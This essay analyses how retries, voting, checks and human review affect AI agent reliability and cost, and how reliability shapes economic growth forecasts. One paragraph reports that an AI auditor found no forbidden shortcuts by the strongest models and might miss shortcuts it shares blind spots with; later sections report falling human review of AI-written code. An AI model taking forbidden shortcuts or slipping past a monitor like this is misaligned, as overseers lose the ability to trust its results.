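A firm that needs 99% reliability may be able to get it from an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. It can pay for repeated attempts, votes among several answers, smaller steps with a check after each, or human review of the results. These methods work very well if the agent's mistakes are random and much less well if it fails on the same tasks every time.

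### Retrying and voting

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts, its attempts are independent, and a perfect check shows whether each one worked. The agent fails three times in a row on 0.2³ = 0.8% of tasks, so allowing up to three attempts raises the success rate to 99.2%. The average task takes 1.24 attempts. At the first section's prices ($5 for an attempt, $20 for a check and $100 for a person to do the job), the average cost is about $32 per task, including the jobs a person has to do after three failures. With only one checked attempt before a person takes over, the average is $45.

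The quality of the check matters more than the number of tries. If the check catches 90% of errors and never rejects good work, an agent that retries until something passes is still wrong on 2.4% of tasks. If each undetected error costs $10,000, the average loss is $244 a task, far more than the cost of having a person do it. If the check catches 99% of errors, the loss falls to about $25 a task and the total cost is about $56. Reaching 99.9% reliability this way would take a check that catches about 99.6% of errors.

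When no check is available, the firm can run the same task several times and take the most common answer. If an agent makes three independent attempts at a yes-or-no question, each with an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. Getting past 99% by voting takes 13 attempts, about ten times as many as retrying with a perfect check needs on average.

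The next table compares the independent agent with two agents whose failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The first always succeeds on 70% of tasks, always fails on 10% and has an even chance on the other 20%, so it also averages 80%. The second has the pattern METR found near GPT-5's time horizon, rounded to thirds, so it always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and has an even chance on the rest.

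| Agent | One attempt | Up to three tries, perfect check | Unlimited tries, perfect check | Majority of three | Majority of a very large odd number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 80% on every task | 80% | 99.2% | 100% | 89.6% | nearly 100% |
| Concentrated, 80% on average | 80% | 87.5% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Thirds, 50% on average | 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 50% | 50% |

Majority voting doesn't help the two agents with concentrated failures, because when each attempt has a 50% chance of being right, so does the majority vote. Retrying helps them only a little.

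### Errors that models share

Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two voters' errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives the number of independent voters to which N correlated ones are equivalent:

effective voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

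If the correlation between voters' errors (ρ) is 0.3, ten voters are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number is worth more than 3.4. When the votes are repeated samples from one model, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right as the number of samples grows. Voting can therefore help on open-ended problems. If a model gets the right answer only 40% of the time but its wrong answers are all different, the right answer still wins the vote.

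Using several models should lower ρ, but different models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Some of that gap probably comes from giving weaker models an equal vote. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so perfectly checking their answers would have been far more accurate than the vote.

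Models from the same developer tend to overlap even more. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, shows that a large family of closely related models can contribute roughly one effective vote, even though a simple count gives it many. It proposes giving each family a single vote, which helps when one family is much larger than the others and each family is right more often than not.

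Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured the effect on a larger scale, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models on tests that required accepting good cases and rejecting bad ones. They estimated each model's errors from half of the questions and predicted how committees would do on the other half. A calculation that assumed independent errors explained 84% of the variation in the committees' losses, and one that allowed for shared errors explained 97%. Assuming independence is therefore good enough for ordinary purposes but misleading for a firm that wants several nines of reliability. In their model, shared errors set a minimum error rate for majority voting, however large the committee.

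An AI checker can share blind spots with the AI it checks, as Catalini and colleagues warned. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models plan machine-learning experiments, used an auditor built on Claude Opus 5.5 to look for forbidden shortcuts. The auditor flagged none of the official submissions by the strongest current models, including Opus 5.5. People confirmed the cases it flagged in other runs, which guards against false alarms, but the auditor could still miss a shortcut that Opus 5.5 doesn't recognise as one.

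### A million steps without an error

Splitting a long job into small checked steps greatly reduces the work lost to failures. Suppose a job has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The agent gets all 100 right in about 0.6% of attempts, so if it restarts the job after every failed final check, it needs about 169 attempts on average, or 16,900 steps. If a perfect check follows each step and the agent repeats only the failed ones, it needs about 105 steps on average.

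Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this idea to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading reasoning models working alone had reliably solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed with more.

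MAKER gives each move to a fresh copy of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, which receives only the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It votes on every move by asking for answers until one is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

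The chance of solving the whole puzzle is this number raised to the power s, the number of moves. The table assumes that one answer in 1,000 is wrong, roughly the rate Meyerson and colleagues report for short answers.

| Required lead, k | Answers per move | Chance of a perfect solution, 20 disks | Chance of a perfect solution, 30 disks (about 1.07 billion moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | practically zero | practically zero |
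| 2 | about 2 | 35% | practically zero |
| 3 | about 3 | 99.9% | 34% |
| 4 | about 4 | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

Tripling the cost turns certain failure into near-certain success, and a task a thousand times longer needs only one more vote per move. Total cost therefore grows as s × ln s, where s is the number of moves, which is only slightly faster than the task's length. Costs stay this low only if the steps are small. An agent that does 500 moves at once, each with 99% accuracy, gets all of them right less than 1% of the time, and by the same formulas each move costs about 150 times as much.

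In the actual run, with k = 3, MAKER made no errors. It also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were often signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Over-long answers were wrong about 10% of the time. Discarding these answers did little to lower the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Two wrong votes on the same move are much more dangerous than two on different moves. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

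The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Every step is known in advance, all steps are about equally hard, a short line of text describes everything the next agent needs, and a program can check whether two answers match. MAKER also received the strategy in its instructions. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle too, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a long plan.

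Most office work has no such list of steps. A consultant's report contains thousands of small decisions, and two good versions may agree on few of them. The model will usually be wrong on some of these decisions, where voting makes things worse, and one such step in a chain is enough to ruin the result. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and the wrong answers agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right one only 23% of the time, and requiring a larger lead lowers that further.

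Meyerson and colleagues call the limits of decomposition an open question. Their preliminary experiments, in which agents split multiplication problems into parts themselves, gave encouraging results, but multiplication also has exact answers. MAKER shows that a small error rate per step need not prevent agents from completing very long tasks. It does not show how many jobs can be divided into steps small and clear enough for voting to work.

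### The cost of a finished task

Extra attempts matter less if each one is cheap. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the price of a given level of ability falls between fivefold and tenfold a year. At the slower rate, a vote among 13 attempts would cost as much in 19 months as a single attempt costs today. But the paper also found that much of the progress on tests came from using more expensive models, so the cost of the best available work may not fall.

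Ord raises the worry that the cost of running agents could grow faster than their time horizons. If the length of tasks agents can do and the cost of running them on those tasks both triple each year, agents stay as competitive with people as they were. If the cost grows faster, progress on METR's chart partly reflects rising spending, and agents become less competitive as their horizons grow.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models do tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer.

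Even when an AI attempt costs 3% of a human's price, a finished task costs more than 3%. In the next table, a person costs $100 per task, an AI attempt costs $3 and a perfect check costs $20. The agent succeeds half the time, and a person does the tasks it fails.

| Average cost per task | One attempt | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | $73 | $59.50 | $52.75 |
| A third always succeed, a third always fail, a third are coin flips | $73 | $76 | $82 |

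Retrying saves money when failures are independent, but every retry loses money when they follow the thirds pattern, because the firm pays for more checks on tasks the agent was never going to finish. The price of the AI makes little difference in either row. Halving it would save $1.50 on a single attempt, while cutting the cost of a check from $20 to $1 would save $19 and make retrying worthwhile again.

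Firms that can afford it have been spending heavily anyway. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. According to TechRadar, that figure rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October, while the figure for the researcher at the 90th percentile rose from $11,000 to $23,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, $2,400 buys two working days of a skilled programmer's time.

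These are list prices, so they overstate what the computing costs OpenAI. The totals also don't separate failed attempts and checks from new work, and much of the growth probably comes from researchers running more agents at once. But staff evidently think the agents are worth the cost, even though the agents finish only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. In an OpenAI survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months.

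### Budgets that stop helping

Spending more on an agent makes it more reliable only while it still has something useful to try. In its July work on the expenditure horizon (the budget at which an agent and a person produce the same improvement), METR asked why a firm can't simply run a good agent twice. On that reasoning, an agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget should also beat a person on a $2,000 budget.

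METR explains this with a model of apple picking, in which the apples are possible improvements. An agent can reach only certain kinds. It picks those quickly and cheaply, and then its progress flattens, while a person can reach higher and keeps going. Earlier spending on the agent uses up the improvements it can find, but earlier spending on human work does not. This is another form of the thirds pattern, with the unreachable apples corresponding to the tasks an agent always fails.

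METR saw this flattening in its contest to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments on rented processors made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted some of that money. A more efficient setup would have made the improvements cheaper, but METR doubts it would have found bigger ones. Even the best horizon, about $3,300, is small beside the roughly $250,000 of human work that had gone into the contest, according to The Decoder. That work wasn't especially efficient either, since the contributors METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

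Newer models do much better, at least on tasks designed to give quick feedback. In October, Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight research tasks. Each participant designed experiments, which a separate AI agent coded and ran for up to 40 hours on one processor. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best result became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the expert's result with less than half the computing time (the expert used 2.3 times as much, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run.

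An agent that outperforms people at every budget has no expenditure horizon as METR defines it, because its performance curve never crosses theirs. METR says that if this held across AI research, the research would count as automated under many companies' definitions. The result covers only eight easily checked tasks, far from all of AI research, but it makes METR's July figures look dated.

TasteVal also suggests that efficiency improves faster than the quality of the final result. Since December 2025, the best models' advantage in computing time has doubled about every 3 months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Expert-level work will therefore keep getting cheaper for firms, while work much better than that will arrive more slowly.

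### What people still check

Human review is the most common safeguard and the hardest to expand. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. OpenAI's GDPval test suggests that checking work takes a seventh of the time a person would need to do it. At that rate, if agents work at a human pace, checking everything would take each researcher about three and a half hours a day. If agents work twice as fast, it would take about seven.

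In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within a year. The firm measured output in merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to approve. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer doubled in the tenth month, and by then AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

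| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

Multiplying the volumes by the shares shows that the number of pull requests that got a written comment from a person grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, but came to approve twice as many changes without comment as before.

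Quality didn't visibly suffer. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these signs appear within days or weeks, and He and colleagues warn that they miss slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. It had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gains are probably close to the best case.

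AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Spending on the firm's main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer in nine months, or very roughly from $2 to $19 per pull request. At $150 an hour, $19 buys less than eight minutes of a programmer's time, so a careful human review probably costs more than the AI that wrote the code.

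Open-source projects, where volunteers and companies develop software in public, show a similar decline in review, though there is more disagreement over the cause. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most changes written jointly by people and AI close without an explicit review, and that changes from people who don't own the code are accepted faster than those from core members.

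*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI research projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally, suggesting that a few very active contributors caused it. For people running fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Review seems to decline most when one person starts producing far more than colleagues can read.

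The reviews that do happen may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. He et al. found longer waits and more comments but no extra rounds. They compared each author with themselves, which removes differences between people who use AI and those who don't.

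In these studies, firms and projects responded to the burden of checking mostly by checking less. In the break-even model, that is sensible when errors are rare or do little damage. It is a poor choice if errors do serious damage and take a year to appear, and none of these studies follows the code long enough to tell whether they do.

### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars have gone all the way from an impressive demonstration to a product that works without a driver. Google began its project in 2009. Eleven years later, in October 2020, Waymo, the company that grew out of it, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix suburbs with wide roads and little rain. Expansion to other cities took several more years.

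Waymo's reports to California's vehicle regulator give a rough idea of the pace. A human driver took over about once every 1,200 test miles in the 2015 report and once every 30,000 in the 2020 report. That 24-fold improvement in five years is about 1.4 nines, or one nine every three and a half years, which is slower than Karpathy's loose count of two or three nines in five years at Tesla. Both figures are crude, and companies decide which interventions to report and where to test.

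Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2023), compared its first 7.1 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars were in 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with about 2.8 for human drivers. Human drivers therefore avoid such a crash on about 99.9997% of miles, and Waymo on about 99.99996%. In a later study of 56.7 million miles, to January 2025, crashes causing serious injury were 85% rarer than with human drivers, though such crashes are so rare that the estimate is uncertain.

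At the highest levels of reliability, showing that a system is reliable takes longer than making it so. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND study *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That would take a fleet of 100 test cars, driving day and night, about twelve and a half years. The same statistics explain why METR would need 300 tasks for each point on a 99% horizon.

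Waymo had raised about $11 billion by late 2024, on top of what Google had already spent. General Motors put more than $10 billion into a rival, Cruise, but stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, a year after one of them struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but they can still ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations.

Driving is a poor guide to how soon office work will be automated. A wrong turn can kill someone, whereas many wrong answers in an office waste an hour. A firm can also test a software agent on thousands of copies of a task at once and use it in every office as soon as it is ready, while Waymo had to map each city and test its cars there. But driving is one job with one set of rules, and developers of driverless cars could concentrate on its unusual cases for a decade. Offices contain thousands of different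 jobs, and developers of agents will give only a few of them that much attention.

Self-driving cars also had a clear reliability target, because police and insurers had counted human crashes for decades. Few employers know how often their own accountants, lawyers or programmers make a serious mistake, so they can't say how reliable an agent would need to be to replace those workers.

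## How much economic growth depends on the last errors

Economists who forecast AI's effect on growth also have to judge how reliable AI will be, though few say so. That judgement is usually implicit in their estimates of how much work AI will take on and how much cheaper that work will become.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, made one of the best-known cautious forecasts in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which he circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. He forecasts total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined input of labour and capital. His method uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that when some tasks become a little cheaper,

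gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu used two earlier estimates to work out the share of work affected. AI could affect about 20% of the work in the US economy, and firms would find it profitable to use AI on about 23% of that within ten years, which makes 4.6%. He estimated the saving in labour costs at 27% by averaging the results of experiments in which people did writing and customer-service work with an AI's help. Wages are a little over half of total costs, so the saving in total costs is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

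He considers even this too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. In harder tasks, the right decision depends on context, and there may be no objective measure of success. He lowered his 2024 estimate to about 0.53% to allow for smaller savings on such tasks.

The formula has no term for error rates, but both inputs depend on them. People in the experiments read and corrected what the AI wrote, so the 27% already accounts for some errors and some checking. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that estimated how well a system would have to perform each task and whether building one that good would be cost-effective.

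### Which input reliability changes

At the first section's prices, a person costs $100 a task, an AI attempt $5 and a perfect check $20. If a person redoes the failures, the firm saves a percentage of the $100 equal to the AI's success rate minus 25 percentage points. Acemoglu's 27% saving therefore corresponds to a 52% success rate. The table keeps wages at 53% of total costs and gives the gain in TFP over the whole period.

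| Share of tasks affected | 52% success, checked (Acemoglu's saving) | 80% success, checked | 99% success, checked | No errors, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 0.66% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| 40% | 5.8% | 11.7% | 15.8% | 20.3% |

With the share of tasks fixed at 4.6%, perfect AI would multiply Acemoglu's estimate by only about three and a half. Using AI on all of the 20% of work he thought it could affect would more than quadruple the estimate, even if AI's success rate stayed the same. In practice, greater reliability also leads to wider use, because AI breaks even on more tasks.

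Eliminating the last errors saves roughly the cost of the check they make necessary. Going from 99% success with a $20 check to perfect work without one raises the saving from $74 to $95 a task. If the check costs $60, the saving nearly triples, from $34 to $95. When checks are cheap, eliminating the last errors therefore adds very little to the total saving. OpenAI's GDPval test suggested that checking costs about a seventh as much as having a person do the task.

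Acemoglu's view has changed only a little since 2024. In May 2026 he said it had not changed much, according to Digital Today. In July, in Conversations with Tyler's *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (2026), he said he would revise his numbers up "a little bit, but not radically". He explained that models had improved faster than he expected, but the applications firms need to use them had developed slowly. He thinks agents might change that within two or three years by giving smaller firms off-the-shelf products.

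Acemoglu's host, the economist Tyler Cowen, suggested that AI could easily add half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, as the computer boom of the late 1990s did. Acemoglu answered that this would be amazing and that he expected a year or two of rapid growth within an otherwise unremarkable decade. Half a point a year is about 5% over ten years. If that is a gain in total factor productivity, firms would have to use AI on about 35% of tasks at Acemoglu's average saving, or on about 17% with an AI that succeeds 80% of the time.

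His remaining objection is partly about reliability. Fortune (2026) reports his view that most studies of AI and productivity cover easy, well-defined tasks, which are not typical of the economy. He says hard tasks need new kinds of tools that can reliably distil the best research.

### Anthropic's estimate after errors

Anthropic, an AI company, has published the clearest example of a forecast with an explicit reliability assumption. In November 2025 it estimated that widespread use of its current models would raise US labour productivity (output per hour worked) by 1.8% a year for ten years. Two months later, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the calculation in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, this time allowing for failure.

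The data came from a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, and a million exchanges through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone, how long it took with AI, and whether it succeeded. The average Claude.ai task would have taken 3.1 hours alone and took about 15 minutes with AI. The success rate was 67% on Claude.ai and 49% on the API.

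Appel and colleagues turned the time savings into logarithms, weighted them by each task's share of wages and added up the results. To allow for failure, they multiplied each task's saving by its success rate before adding. In a second adjustment, they treated the tasks within an occupation as complements, so that tasks AI doesn't speed up limit the gains from the others. The estimates below are in percentage points of labour productivity growth a year.

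| Calculation | Claude.ai | API |
|---|---|---|
| Time savings only | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Allowing for failures | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Allowing for bottleneck tasks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Allowing for both | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Allowing for failures cuts the first estimate by a third for Claude.ai and by almost half for the API. When the calculation includes the bottlenecks, allowing for failures lowers the estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points, because failures on a task matter less when other tasks already limit what the worker can produce.

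Even the lower figures are large by historical standards. Appel and colleagues note that an extra percentage point a year would return US productivity growth to its pace in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The one-point estimate comes from AI models that failed a third to a half of the time.

But their rule for failures favors the AI. Multiplying a saving by 67% makes sense if a task has parts and the worker uses AI only on the parts where it works. If a failed attempt leaves a person to do the whole task, the lost time is much greater. Applying the average twelvefold speedup on Claude.ai to every task gives a rough comparison, again in points a year.

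| Success rate | Saving multiplied by success rate | A person redoes every failure |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Under either rule, the last percentage point of reliability adds less than 0.1 points of growth. It would matter more if AI became much faster. With a twelvefold speedup, redoing 1% of tasks without the speedup adds about 12% to the time spent, but with a hundredfold speedup it doubles the time.

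The estimate has serious weaknesses. Claude judges its own success, and Appel and colleagues compared those judgements with a person's on only a small set of conversations, mainly to check whether they were directionally correct. A task counts as a success if it contains an error that neither Claude nor the user noticed. Users also choose which tasks to bring, and if they avoid those they expect to fail, the success rates are higher than they would be for work in general. The API records are single exchanges, so a mistake corrected in a later exchange still counts against the model.

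The biggest source of uncertainty is the choice of which tasks to count, which is unrelated to errors. Appel and colleagues counted only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, a cut-off they chose because it reproduced their earlier result. Including tasks with as few as 15 appearances would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year.

The data predate Claude Opus 4.5, and the calculation holds both the models and how people use them constant for a decade. A later edition, published in March (Anthropic, 2026), found that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. Part of the measured success rate therefore reflects users' skill, so the rate could rise without a better model.

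Acemoglu's figure is for TFP and Anthropic's is for labour productivity, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. If labour receives 60% of income, Anthropic's 1.2 points of labour productivity correspond to about 0.7 points of TFP, still more than ten times Acemoglu's 0.07. Most of that difference comes from the saving on each task, which is 92% of a worker's time with a twelvefold speedup and 27% of labour costs in Acemoglu's calculation.

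### Weak links

Hulten's theorem, which estimates a productivity gain by multiplying the affected tasks' share of GDP by their cost saving, works for small changes. If AI makes some tasks almost free, the remaining tasks matter more and more, and the estimate is no longer accurate. Economists use the term "weak link" for a task that AI can't do and that limits the output of everything that depends on it.

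Suppose a job takes ten hours, and AI does nine of them at no cost while a person spends the tenth checking. The worker can finish ten jobs in the time one used to take, and no improvement in the nine automated hours can raise that number. If AI does only half of the hours, the worker can finish at most two. In general, if AI does a share s of the hours, output per worker can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its original level.

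Errors lower the gain because someone has to redo the work. In the next table, a one-hour check catches every failure, and after each failure a person redoes the AI's nine hours of work by hand.

| Success rate on the nine hours | Human hours per job | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 | 1.8 times |
| 80% | 2.8 | 3.6 times |
| 90% | 1.9 | 5.3 times |
| 99% | 1.09 | 9.2 times |
| 100%, every job checked | 1.0 | 10 times |
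| 100%, one job in ten checked | 0.1 | 100 times |

Raising success from 99% to 100% adds only 9% to output if the firm still checks every job. If the firm trusts the AI enough to check only one job in ten, output rises another tenfold. A firm with an almost perfect AI can still miss a large gain because nobody can show that it is safe to check fewer jobs.

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies the same reasoning to whole economies in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). He notes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer if people needed everything else in the same proportions.

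Jones concludes that growth will speed up only when AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He adds that weak links may bring AI's dangers sooner even as they delay its benefits, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use US data to estimate how automation has contributed to growth. They find that on individual tasks, machine productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than human productivity. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving work to machines, whose productivity improves faster. About half of past growth came from automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

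Jones and Tonetti's growth forecasts vary widely with how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a result in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where everything improves at the speed of computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) argues that even this is too slow and forecasts at least 30% by then, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier. Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.

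### O-ring jobs

Weak links limit how much a worker can produce, and errors can also spoil work that is otherwise good. The economist Michael Kremer described this second effect in 1993 with a model named after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. His model multiplies the quality of every step to get the value of a product, so one bad step ruins the rest. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat but still spoils the music.

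Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, ask what happens when a machine takes over some of the tasks in such a job. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so they can spend more of it on each remaining task and do it better. In a simple version, the job has five tasks, the worker starts by spending a fifth of the day on each, and quality rises in proportion to the time spent. The table gives the machine's quality relative to the worker's initial quality.

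| Tasks automated | Output if the machine matches the worker's starting quality | Machine quality needed for this last step to raise output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times | above 0.41 |
| 2 | 4.6 times | above 0.53 |
| 3 | 6.3 times | above 0.74 |
| 4 | 5.0 times | above 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 times | above 5.0 |

The first task is worth automating even if the machine is less than half as good as the worker, because the worker can then do the other four better. Automating the fifth improves quality only if the machine is five times as good, because the worker would otherwise spend the whole day on that task. If quality rises only with the square root of time, the thresholds still rise, but from 0.64 to 2.2. A firm that automates everything also saves the worker's wage, so it may accept a lower threshold than the one in the last row.

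On this account, imperfect AI can be valuable early on, and the demand for reliability rises as automation proceeds. Gans and Goldfarb show that labour income can rise while automation is partial, because it raises the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do. They conclude that the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many people AI will displace.

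Anthropic's data also suggest that counting the tasks AI can do can be a misleading way to measure how much of a job it can do. Appel and colleagues estimate how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully, weighting each task by the time it takes and Claude's success rate. Claude covers only two of data-entry workers' nine tasks, but they score among the highest because one of the two fills most of their day. Claude covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but they score lower than that share would suggest because the other half includes hands-on research with laboratory equipment.

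Where several automated steps follow one another, greater reliability can raise productivity suddenly. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model firms that group consecutive AI steps into chains and find that productivity rises non-linearly with AI quality. As an illustration, suppose a job has ten steps and a person's check takes the same effort whether it covers one step or the whole chain. With 70% success per step, retrying the chain until it passes takes about 35 checks, compared with 14 if the person checks each step. With 99% success, the chain needs about 1.1 checks and step-by-step checking about 10. The chain needs fewer checks once each step succeeds more than about 77% of the time, and most of the saving in human attention is reached by 99%.

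### The two sides on the same numbers

Those who expect slow growth use these models to argue that a small amount of work AI can't do reliably will hold back everything else. Those who expect fast growth reply that AI with many faults can still free most of a worker's time. Both claims follow from the same arithmetic, and which one matters more depends on how much of the economy AI has reached.

The next table is based on three assumptions: every job that AI affects is like the ten-hour job above, people want all goods in fixed proportions, and workers whose time AI frees move to the work that remains. Each cell gives the total rise in output per worker.

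| Share of the economy's work in affected jobs | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success | No errors, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| 50% | 29% | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| 90% | 68% | 184% | 405% | 900% |

If AI affects a tenth of the economy, 80% success already delivers about 70% of the possible gain. The last errors hardly matter in this case, because the other nine tenths of the economy are what limits growth. If AI affects half of the economy, 80% success still delivers more than half of the possible gain. Large gains are therefore plausible before AI is fully reliable. Estimates from METR's curves imply a delay of two or three years in reaching 99% success, which would postpone only part of these gains.

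In the bottom row, going from 99% success with checks to perfect work without them raises output per worker from about five times its old level to ten. Forecasting explosive growth therefore requires a very strong assumption about reliability, while forecasting modest gains over the next decade does not. Growth at Bayesian Investor's 30% a year would double output about every two and a half years, which would soon exhaust the gains available from AI that people still had to check.

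The table's simplifications could understate or overstate the gains. It leaves out buyers switching towards whatever AI makes cheaper, which would raise the gains. In Appel and colleagues' calculation, making tasks easy to substitute for one another raises the original 1.8 points to between 2.2 and 2.6. The table also assumes that checking catches every error. If some errors got through, the losses would fall on customers or later stages of production, and measured output might not show them.

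The last tasks to be automated may also matter less in the long run than the weak-link argument suggests. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) model AI that improves with the data it collects. If AI eventually automates everything, the share of tasks that people do shrinks more and more slowly. If that share fell in inverse proportion to time, going from 10% to 1% would take ten times as long as going from 100% to 10%. Growth in their model can still become explosive because firms keep accumulating capital, while wages stagnate.

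### What the 2026 scenarios assume

Anthropic published a set of economic scenarios in September 2026. Business Today's *Rapid AI growth threatens to unemployment spike beyond historic recession levels* reports that US GDP in 2030 reaches $36.3 trillion in the "substantial" scenario, about 8% above a path without AI, and $44.4 trillion in the "extreme" scenario, about 32% above that path. The table above gives 8% when AI affects a tenth of the economy's work with 80% success, and 29% when it affects half with 50% success. Neither scenario therefore requires near-perfect AI, but the extreme one requires firms to reorganise a large part of the economy within about four years.

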